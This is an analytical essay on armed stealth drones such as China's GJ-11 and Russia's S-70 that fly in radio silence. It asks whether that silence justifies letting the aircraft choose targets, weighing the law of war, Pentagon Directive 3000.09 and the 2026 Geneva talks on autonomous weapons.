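| Operators are responsible throughout, but the aircraft follows a plan near the target | Nothing during the silent phase | As long as the plan allows |

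Steering by hand is the least likely option, despite the remark about attitude. A tailless flying wing generally needs a computer to keep it stable, and a high-orbit satellite link would add a delay of about half a second. Operators probably choose a heading or a task and let the software move the control surfaces, as nEUROn's operators did. But if they must check the results throughout the flight, the GJ-11 can never be silent in the strict sense. The US Air Force's promise that a human keeps control of its CCAs "at all times" has the same problem.

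The radio horizon also limits the cabin's direct contact with a high-flying aircraft to roughly 425 km. Zhang puts the combat radius of the naval version close to that of China's J-20 and J-35 fighters, which presumably means well over 1,000 km. The cabin would therefore need a satellite or a relay aircraft for much of a long mission. Moving the cabin forward extends its direct reach, but its transmissions can show an enemy where it is. The cabin may also be mobile because crews want it near the runway for take-off and landing.

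CCTV lists air strikes and the suppression of air defences among the GJ-11's missions. Suppression often means attacking radars and launchers that move, so operators would most need current information where transmitting is most dangerous. The aircraft could find some targets without radar. Zhang describes a window under its nose for a sensor that typically has visible-light, infrared and laser channels. Using the laser to guide a bomb would end strict silence, as it did for the F-117.

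Zhang also says the bay can hold loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack. An operator might approve the launch of one before a person or a machine has found the target. A reviewer would then need to know whether the munition has its own link to a person, because the GJ-11's link would no longer be enough to show whether a person chose the target.

The best guess is a mixture of these arrangements, in which people supervise the aircraft closely on the way, it receives but does not transmit during its approach, and people have approved its targets beforehand. No public Chinese statement appears to confirm this. CCTV's sentence is reasonable evidence that people supervise the aircraft in training, but much weaker evidence about what they could see or stop over a defended target.

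### Autonomy in Chinese military writing

Chinese writers generally give the human in the fighter the senior role. *The race for sixth generation fighter supremacy* (2025), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, cites concepts that the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found in Chinese writings. In each one, the crewed fighter stays beyond the reach of enemy weapons and commands drones ahead of it. Many Chinese articles credit humans with experience, intuition, initiative and the art of command, and machines with lower cost, fewer environmental restrictions, a lack of fear and the ability to close in on a target.

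This division of labour would suit a receive-only drone, as long as the fighter's crew did not need the drone's pictures of the target.

TWZ considers the J-16 and the two-seat J-20 likely controllers. The three-aircraft formation in the 2025 film is consistent with this, but flying together for a camera is not evidence that one aircraft was commanding another. Jamming by the J-16D in the formation might make the GJ-11's messages harder for a defender to pick out, though it might also interfere with the link.

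The Royal Australian Air Force describes the Chinese approach as improving software and algorithms to bring autonomous systems into air operations, and contrasts it with an American emphasis on advanced autonomy. The distinction is unclear, because advanced autonomy depends largely on software and algorithms.

In November 2026, Song described two forms of cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In one, crewed aircraft control drones that attack, detect and guide weapons to targets farther away. In the other, drones with highly advanced AI accompany fighters into air combat as true wingmen. He said these drones are still under development and "not yet a reality". State-media commentators have little reason to understate Chinese abilities, so the admission deserves some weight. But it concerns air combat and doesn't rule out software that selects ground targets.

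Neither Song nor CCTV explains what the GJ-11 does with its weapons when it can't send or receive signals. China's silence proves little, since American officials haven't said publicly what a CCA does in that situation either.

### The naval GJ-21

The GJ-21 is a version of the GJ-11 for ships. Guo and Liu (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV* that in late October 2026 a GJ-21 took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with a catapult. Zhang told them the aircraft could serve as a "door kicking" aircraft against heavily defended targets. He also said it was stealthier than fighters in service, but gave no figures.

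Zhang said the GJ-21 can drop small guided glide bombs, but the report does not mention any weapon release in this trial. Like the X-47B's landings, the trial tested operation from a deck. A controller aboard the ship would have another reason to limit transmissions, because they could reveal the ship's presence.

### The S-70 and its intended partner

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is as big as a fighter and weighs around 20 tonnes. Sukhoi, which also makes the Su-57 stealth fighter, first flew it on 3 August 2019. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) cites Russian reports of tests with simulated air-to-air missiles in 2020, unguided bombs (reported in January 2021) and guided missiles in 2022. The Aviationist's summary of these reports does not identify who approved any weapon release.

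By 2021 the Russian defence ministry reportedly planned to place S-70s in Su-57 squadrons, possibly one per squadron. Jennings writes in *Ukraine conflict*, for Janes, that the ministry had described the S-70 as a "sensor-amplifier" that flies ahead of the Su-57 and sends information back to its pilot. The S-70 cannot keep radio silence while doing this.

| Kind of evidence | What there is | What it supports |
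|---|---|---|
| Official footage | Ministry images of an S-70 flying with a Su-57 | The two types have flown together |
| Official and state-media statements | Weapons tests; the "sensor-amplifier" role | The intended use |
| Physical evidence | Wreckage in Ukraine, with part of a glide bomb | An armed S-70 was lost there |
| Outside inference | Jamming, or a Su-57 relaying commands | Possible causes and methods |

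### The loss near Kostiantynivka

On 5 October 2024, people near the eastern Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka, about 20 km from the front line, filmed two white trails in the sky. In the videos, a third streak leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one ahead. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* describes a bright orange flash where the trails crossed. At first, watchers could not tell whether a Russian jet had been shot down by another Russian jet or by a Ukrainian one.

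The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, and photographs showed that it was an S-70. Most accounts identified the other aircraft as a Su-57, although Jennings notes that its type cannot be determined from the video. Photographs from the site also showed what looked like the nose of a partly destroyed glide bomb, a winged bomb that an aircraft can release at a distance from its target.

Russian and Ukrainian accounts on social media soon said that the S-70's controllers had lost control of it and that its escort had destroyed it. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence ministry officials, who said that it had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying jet had shot it down for safety. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC published its account. *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (Black, Kennedy and Lucas, 2024), a commentary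 by RAND researchers, states as fact that the aircraft "flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory". Loss of control is the best reading of the evidence, but the public evidence is mostly anonymous Russian statements and the unusual fact that the S-70's own escort shot it down.

Three explanations compete for why control failed:

| Explanation | What supports it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault on board | The unnamed officials; the S-70 was still a prototype | The officials had reason to deny Ukraine any credit |
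| Ukrainian jamming | Analysts' opinion; both armies jam heavily | No official Ukrainian claim at the time |
| A link failure without jamming | A relay through the Su-57 would add another point of failure | The relay is one expert's suggestion |

The glide bomb doesn't show which of them is right. Jennings takes it as a sign of a combat mission, which weakens the claim that this was a test flight. But the BBC suggests that Russia may have been testing the aircraft in combat conditions, and a prototype can malfunction on either kind of flight.

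Jamming the link would have been harder if the escort was giving the commands from close by. With similar antennas, a jammer 25 km from the S-70 needs 25 times the power of a transmitter 5 km away for its signal to arrive at the same strength. Navigation satellite signals are far weaker and would have been easier to jam, and an aircraft that had lost track of its position might well wander. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

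A broken link also doesn't explain by itself why the S-70 kept going. The X-45A switched to a contingency route when it lost contact, and a working S-70 programmed to turn back should have headed for Russia. Perhaps it had no such programming, or the fault went beyond the radio. Planners may also have programmed it to continue without contact, as they must for a silent strike. No source reports such an instruction, but the possibility matters for any silent mission, because controllers who hear nothing can't tell by radio whether an aircraft is malfunctioning or following its instructions.

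Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, the Kyiv-based aviation expert who suggested the relay, told the BBC that the wreckage might reveal whether the S-70 had its own radars to find targets or carried weapons with coordinates already programmed. Programmed coordinates would be compatible with pre-authorisation. The presence of radars would not show whether a human had to approve the targets they found. Khrapchynskyi also judged from pictures of the crash site that the aircraft's stealth was limited, because of its round engine nozzle and many rivets. If he is right, radio silence would have protected the S-70 less than it would protect a stealthier aircraft.

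### The Russian programme in 2026

The S-70 was due to enter production in 2024. Observers thought Russia had built four prototypes before the loss, and the one that fell may have been the most advanced. No public evidence appears to have emerged since then that the S-70 has entered series production or that a regular unit flies it.

The S-70 programme has not disappeared, though. On 14 August 2026 AEX.RU's *ОАК* (2026), a Russian aviation news report citing the state agency TASS, quoted Sukhoi's design chief, Mikhail Strelets, on a two-seat version of the Su-57. He said the second seat lets the fighter serve as an airborne control post for drones, which is especially important for systems such as the S-70 Okhotnik. One person could handle the drones while the other focused on the main combat task. Strelets added that the aircraft would also help test a combat AI his bureau was still developing.

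He was promoting a new version of his company's fighter, and he described its capabilities rather than anything it had done. Still, a second crew member is a sensible answer to the overload that American officials fear for a single pilot, though it doesn't remove the need to transmit.

### Stopping an aircraft that no longer obeys

The public record does not prove that software on either aircraft has released a weapon at a target no human had approved. China says operators were involved in the GJ-11's strike, and the glide bomb in the S-70's wreckage probably fell with the aircraft. The record also does not prove that a human must approve every release. Someone watching a weapon hit a target on a test range cannot tell whether an operator approved the target a second earlier, a planner approved it that morning, or software picked it. To find out, an assessor would need the release rules and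 a log of what the operators saw and sent.

The S-70's loss is better evidence about the last resort, shooting the aircraft down. Someone, perhaps the pilot, apparently decided that the armed aircraft was no longer under control, and a missile brought it down, which required no radio link to it. The unnamed officials gave safety as the reason, while the BBC assumed that the Russians wanted to keep the aircraft out of enemy hands. If so, they only partly succeeded, since Ukrainian investigators reached the wreckage quickly.

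The method also needed an armed escort close enough to shoot. Both aircraft were flying into range of Ukrainian air defences, and a Russian Telegram channel linked to the air force said that Russia could have lost the Su-57 as well. A stealthy aircraft sent alone, to spare a pilot that danger, would have no escort to shoot it down. At 250 metres per second, the S-70 would take more than six and a half hours to fly its reputed range of 6,000 km. A reviewer should therefore ask what locks the weapons during those hours if the aircraft ignores a recall, and whether that lock works without a link.

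## Judging whether chosen silence justifies letting the aircraft decide

A weapon that chooses its own targets needs no control link. In a 2017 article in the journal *Survival*, physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer described why this appeals to militaries. An enemy has no link to jam or take over, the weapon does not reveal its position by using one, and there is no delay while messages travel. They criticized such weapons, arguing that they would make crises more dangerous because opposing machines could react to each other before people could step in.

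They rightly observe that an aircraft that decides for itself can stay silent. But people who cite radio silence to justify this autonomy wrongly infer that silence requires it.

### What the argument has to establish

The argument needs four claims to be true of the same mission:

1. The mission is needed.
2. The aircraft has to stay silent to carry it out.
3. Nobody can fix the target beforehand.
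4. The aircraft cannot reach a human in time.

In many real missions, at least one of the four claims is false. Planners can choose a bunker as the target before take-off. An escort flying beside a control aircraft with a large radar has little need for silence. If a satellite is watching the launcher the aircraft has found, a human may already know enough to send a go-ahead. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure of each claim, and treats the claims as independent, should be only 41 percent sure that all four are true.

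The claims also tend to conflict. The case for silence is strongest on a short, planned run at a fixed target behind dense defences. On a long search, planners usually can't choose the target in advance, and heat sensors and passive radars have more time to find the aircraft whether or not it transmits.

The way an office describes a mission can determine in advance whether it concludes that radio silence justifies letting the aircraft decide. A mission to "destroy any launcher found in this area" requires somebody or something to choose launchers during the flight. If the mission is instead to "stop missiles from hitting the city", the office also has to consider missile defences, crewed aircraft and patrols that keep their links open.

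Even if all four claims are true, the aircraft can still return without attacking. The argument therefore requires a fifth claim, that attacking a target nobody has approved is better than leaving it alone. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the target is and how often the software is wrong, and radio silence changes neither. In the earlier search among 200 trucks, about two matches in three were trucks, and radio silence would not change that proportion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which calls for the US military to experiment with autonomy now, acknowledges that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, although Russia has come closest with its V2U. An office that relies on the fifth claim should have test results to support it.

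### Why silence is a weaker reason than jamming

The usual case for autonomy starts from a broken link. CSIS lists electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth as things that can cut a drone off from its operator. A decision by the operator's own side to stop transmitting is not on the list, and it differs from jamming in several ways:

| | Jamming | Chosen silence |
|---|---|---|
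| Who stops the messages | The enemy | The aircraft's own side |
| When it begins | When the enemy decides | At a time in the emission plan |
| Who can end it | Mainly the enemy | The aircraft's own side, at once |
| Messages to the aircraft | Often blocked | Usually get through |
| Price of sending a message | It may not get through at any price | A higher risk of losing the aircraft |

Planners know before take-off when the aircraft will be silent. If it will be silent from 2:10 to 3:00 a.m., for example, they can schedule a satellite pass for 2:50, add fuel for a delay, or leave mobile targets to another aircraft. A commander who does none of this and then argues that the aircraft could not reach anyone is relying on a gap the commander created. Similarly, under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a government cannot plead necessity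 if it contributed to the situation. This is only an analogy, because the law of war has its own rules on what necessity permits.

A silent aircraft can also keep listening, and the equipment need not be expensive. The Hoover Institution describes a swarm in which one valuable drone controls many cheap ones, each fitted with only a simple optical receiver. Optical links between drones in flight are still at an early stage, but if designers can put a receiver on a cheap drone, a programme office will struggle to explain why a large stealthy aircraft can't carry one. Listening doesn't solve the whole problem, because the human still needs a source of information about the target.

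The case for silence also depends on what it protects. On 2 April 2026 an American F-15E fighter went down over Iran, and according to CSIS the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Nobody would mount that rescue for an uncrewed aircraft. So even if a commander is right to refuse a risk to an F-15E, the same risk may be worth taking with an uncrewed aircraft.

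The contrast between chosen silence and jamming has limits. Planners who send an aircraft against a capable enemy expect jamming, so they partly foresee that loss of contact too and should prepare for it in much the same way. But they cannot end jamming as they can end a silence they chose. Jamming is itself a doubtful reason for letting an aircraft choose its targets, so chosen silence, as the weaker reason, offers very little justification.

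### Three replies

An aircraft stays silent because enemy receivers and missiles threaten it. It is fair to call that threat an enemy action, like jamming, and this is a good answer to anyone who treats silence as a free choice. But the threat works by making transmission risky, and how far that risk excuses silence depends on what could be lost. A pilot who stays silent to stay alive has a better excuse than an operator a thousand kilometres away who wants to save a machine.

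Losing an aircraft can also cause harm later. If it was on its way to destroy a radar, that radar may detect the crewed bombers that follow. This harm is real, but two probabilities reduce its expected size. Suppose a message adds 1 percent to the chance of losing the aircraft, and one such loss in four leads to the loss of a bomber with two people on board. The expected loss of life is then 0.01 × 0.25 × 2, or one life for every 200 messages. Other assumptions would give a much higher figure, but an office that makes this argument should state its own assumptions and explain why it did not send a second aircraft.

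The strongest argument for silence is that a message from one uncrewed aircraft could alert the defenders to the whole raid and endanger the crews of any crewed aircraft in it. This argument carries most weight before the first explosion, while the defenders are still unaware of the raid. The uncrewed aircraft can reduce the danger by moving away before it transmits, and it can fly 30 km in two minutes, but an alarm anywhere may still alert the whole defence. However, the presence of crews near the target makes it harder to claim that no human was within reach, because one of them may be able to look at the target and decide.

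All three replies are reasons for the aircraft to stay silent. A commander could accept them all and still order it to bring its weapons home if it finds no target that a human has approved.

### The comparison with cruise missiles

For decades, armed forces have fired cruise missiles that they could not call back after launch, and few lawyers consider the missiles unlawful for that reason. If a missile can fly for an hour without a radio link, it seems unfair to hold an aircraft that does the same to a stricter standard.

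The comparison holds for a silent strike on an approved building, because in both cases people chose the target and the facts can change during the flight. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 1,000 km in 67 minutes. At the 5 percent an hour assumed earlier, the chance that civilians arrive in that time is between 5 and 6 percent. For an aircraft that releases its bomb four hours after the last look, the chance is about 19 percent, so it needs a more recent look to match the missile's risk.

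An uncrewed combat aircraft can wait, or come home and fly again the next day, whereas an older missile is wasted if it hits nothing after launch. This makes an attack by the aircraft on doubtful information harder to excuse.

Ordinary cruise missiles are not a precedent for letting an aircraft choose its targets, but the Israeli Harpy comes closer to one. This weapon, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its library, without a human approving that particular radar. Some anti-ship missiles also pick out a ship with their own sensors after launch. These weapons are evidence that armed forces have accepted some target selection by machines where the target is distinctive and civilians are few, as on the open sea. A military radar has a distinctive signal, but a launcher parked among trucks emits nothing to identify it, and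 detecting either one does not show whether civilians live nearby.

### What the law of precautions asks

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out in Article 57 what attackers must do to spare civilians. Britain, France, Australia, China and Russia are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to:

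- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

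The answer then depends mostly on what "feasible" means. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the word means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons uses the same definition. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* adds factors such as the effect on the mission, the risk to the attacker's own forces, the time and money required, and the likely benefit to civilians.

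Breaking silence is nearly always practically possible, because it takes one command to the transmitter. Whether it is also practicable depends on military considerations, including the risk of being located. Silence is therefore one factor in the legal test, and others can outweigh it. Lawyers disagree about how much danger an attacker must accept for its own soldiers to spare enemy civilians. Most of that disagreement doesn't apply when there is no crew on board and no crewed aircraft nearby. The attacker then has to justify silence by the risk of losing the equipment and whatever it was going to do.

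What is feasible also depends on when the test is applied. Once the aircraft is at the target, it may be too late to arrange a satellite pass or add fuel, but both were feasible the previous evening. The duty falls on the people who planned the attack as well as on anyone who carries it out, so planners have more to do when the silence was scheduled twelve hours earlier. Most states deny that the law obliges them to buy the best available technology, which is a reason not to push this duty too far, but using a receiver that the aircraft already carries is different from buying a new one.

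The duty to cancel an attack applies once a problem "becomes apparent", and Article 57 does not specify to whom. If an analyst at headquarters discovers that the building is a school, the attackers know, wherever the aircraft is. No treaty requires every weapon to be recallable, and such a rule would make artillery unlawful. But if the attackers can leave the aircraft's receivers on with almost no risk of detection and turn them off anyway, they have given up a feasible way to meet the duty. The same reasoning favours an authorisation to attack that expires over one that stays valid until a recall message reaches the aircraft.

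If the aircraft searches for its own targets, its software makes the match, but people still have the duty to verify. They must establish beforehand that the matches will be reliable enough in that place and amid that traffic. They might manage this for a distinctive radar in an empty desert, but the search example suggests that they could not do so for trucks on a busy road, and the aircraft's silence would not make up for that.

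### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers have to consider how its armed forces expect to use the weapon. If a stealthy aircraft will normally fly the most dangerous part of its mission in radio silence, a review based on trials with a working link does not cover its normal use.

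An emission plan can change a weapon's legal character even if the hardware stays the same. Letting the aircraft select targets once the link closes is a different method of warfare from having a human approve each target while the link is open, and it should have its own legal review. So should new software that changes how the aircraft recognises targets. Few states publish their reviews, and the treaty does not require them to, so a legislator may have to ask for the conclusions in confidence.

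### Directive 3000.09 and lost communications

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and other uncrewed platforms. They had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would attack by themselves only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an authorised human operator had already chosen.

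Whether the rule on degraded or lost links covered deliberate silence is open to argument. Read narrowly, it did not, because a link that its owner has switched off is neither degraded nor lost. The broader reading is better, because the rule was meant to stop an aircraft from choosing new targets while its operator was out of contact, and under the narrow reading anyone could avoid the rule by turning off the radio. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also supports the broader reading, since such a weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

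The rule was weaker than a ban because a system that fell outside the paragraph could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

The current known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the sentence on lost communications or any equivalent. Several other provisions still bear on silence:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
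|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Express rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No express rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the system cannot keep to them | Stop, or ask an operator | Stop, or ask an operator |
| Weapons with an autonomous mode | Not singled out | Senior approval, with some exceptions |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

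The requirement to stop or ask an operator comes closest to the missing rule, but it applies only if the aircraft cannot complete the attack within the limits its commander intended. In that case, an aircraft in strict silence must stop, because it can't ask. If the limits are "any launcher in this square before 4 a.m.", the aircraft can attack within them without asking anybody.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, explains two of the changes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He reads the new limits as ruling out weapons unbounded in time and geography, and notes that a weapon with any autonomous mode now needs senior review. On his reading, an aircraft that requests consent when the link is open but selects its own targets when the link is silent would need that review, even if the link were open for 95 percent of its flying hours. Dropping the old rule may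 therefore have less practical effect than it seems. However, the policy no longer includes a plain statement that losing contact does not permit the aircraft to select targets.

Under the directive's definitions, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of tank or aircraft does not qualify as such a group. A weapon sent to attack any launcher of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even if a commander signed an order for the attack.

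Two details of the directive could let a silent mode avoid testing or senior review. The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. Planned silence is intended, so a test team looking only for failures might never test it. The directive also exempts systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, rather than people, from senior review. A CCA that shot down a fighter threatening another CCA might qualify. But the exemption requires that an operator be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, and an operator who receives nothing from the aircraft would seldom know when to do so.

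Officials have misunderstood the policy before. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement, and says he was wrong. In 2023 Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The current clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out a legal review.

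It is also unclear how often the senior review happens. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required one. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and CSIS's analysis both describe the update as still to come, so neither reports the result. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it. A reviewer should ask which version is in force and whether it has a rule on lost communications.

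Soon after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would limit the risks of any policy revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he counted harm to American and allied personnel among those risks. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress has begun work on its own rules.

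The dispute is partly about definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS wants the definition to include software that directs weapons from elsewhere. This would matter for a receive-only aircraft, which might wait for a go-ahead and get it from a program at headquarters that had picked the target by itself. The aircraft would then have followed its instructions even though no human had chosen the target or approved the attack.

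### Where governments and campaigners stand

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale. It also wants humans to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them. A silent aircraft might meet the limits on duration and area, but it would be hard to supervise. Operators could intervene through a working receiver, but the aircraft would not be sending back the information they need to decide when to do so.

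Britain has generally argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. In a 2022 policy paper, it said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. That phrase could include approval given before take-off, and it does not settle whether less involvement is appropriate in a defended area.

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones. Its defence ethics committee drew the distinction in 2021, saying that commanders may assign tasks as important as engagement to partially autonomous weapons, within a framework that the commanders set and remain responsible for. An aircraft that hunts targets under radio silence within a fixed area could arguably fit this category. France has also joined Germany and others in proposing to outlaw weapons completely outside human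 control and regulate the rest.

In papers from 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons it finds unacceptable by five features, including a complete absence of human control while the weapon carries out its task and the impossibility of stopping it once started. If a weapon must have all five, an aircraft that can be recalled would not count as unacceptable, even if it chose every target itself. But China added in 2022 that humans should be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which they could not do with an aircraft whose receivers are off.

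Campaigners for a ban want the strictest limits. In its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* and other material, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control over all others. These rules would almost certainly rule out a silent aircraft that hunts for launchers, but they might allow a silent strike on an approved bunker, depending on how much the people who approved it knew.

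The United States has opposed a new treaty and preferred voluntary commitments. Its term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", could cover either mission, and Human Rights Watch complains that nobody has defined what level is appropriate.

### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was to decide what came next.

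Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported widespread support for a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still provided for negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by 3:30 both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

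Løvold favours a treaty and bases part of his account on what delegates said in the corridors, but others describe the same outcome. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding law. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that an expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding.

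This process is unlikely to produce a binding rule in the next two years on what an aircraft may do out of contact. Supporters of a treaty may pursue one in another forum, but it would not bind Russia or the United States, which are among the countries developing these aircraft, if they stayed out. Reviewers will have to work with the existing law of war and their own governments' policies.

### Questions for anyone who pleads silence

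1. Which receivers make silence necessary, and during which minutes of the flight?
2. How much would one short message add to the chance of losing the aircraft, and where does that figure come from?
3. Would the message endanger a crew? If so, which aircraft are they in, and could one of them look at the target?
4. Could another weapon, a crewed aircraft or an attack on another day do the job?
5. Does the order name particular objects, or a type of object and an area?
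6. Do the receivers stay on until the weapon leaves the aircraft? If not, what does turning them off gain?
7. What does the aircraft do if it hears nothing, and does a person or a program send the go-ahead?
8. When will a human last see the target, and what could have changed between then and the planned release?
9. What happens if the aircraft finds something that nobody has approved? If it may attack, how many of its matches would be wrong in that area, with that traffic?
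10. If jamming had cut the link, would the aircraft still be allowed to choose? If not, why does switching the link off make a difference?
11. Did the legal review cover the silent mode with the software now installed, and under which version of the national policy?
12. Who decided that silence was worth more than another look at the target, and did that person sign for it?
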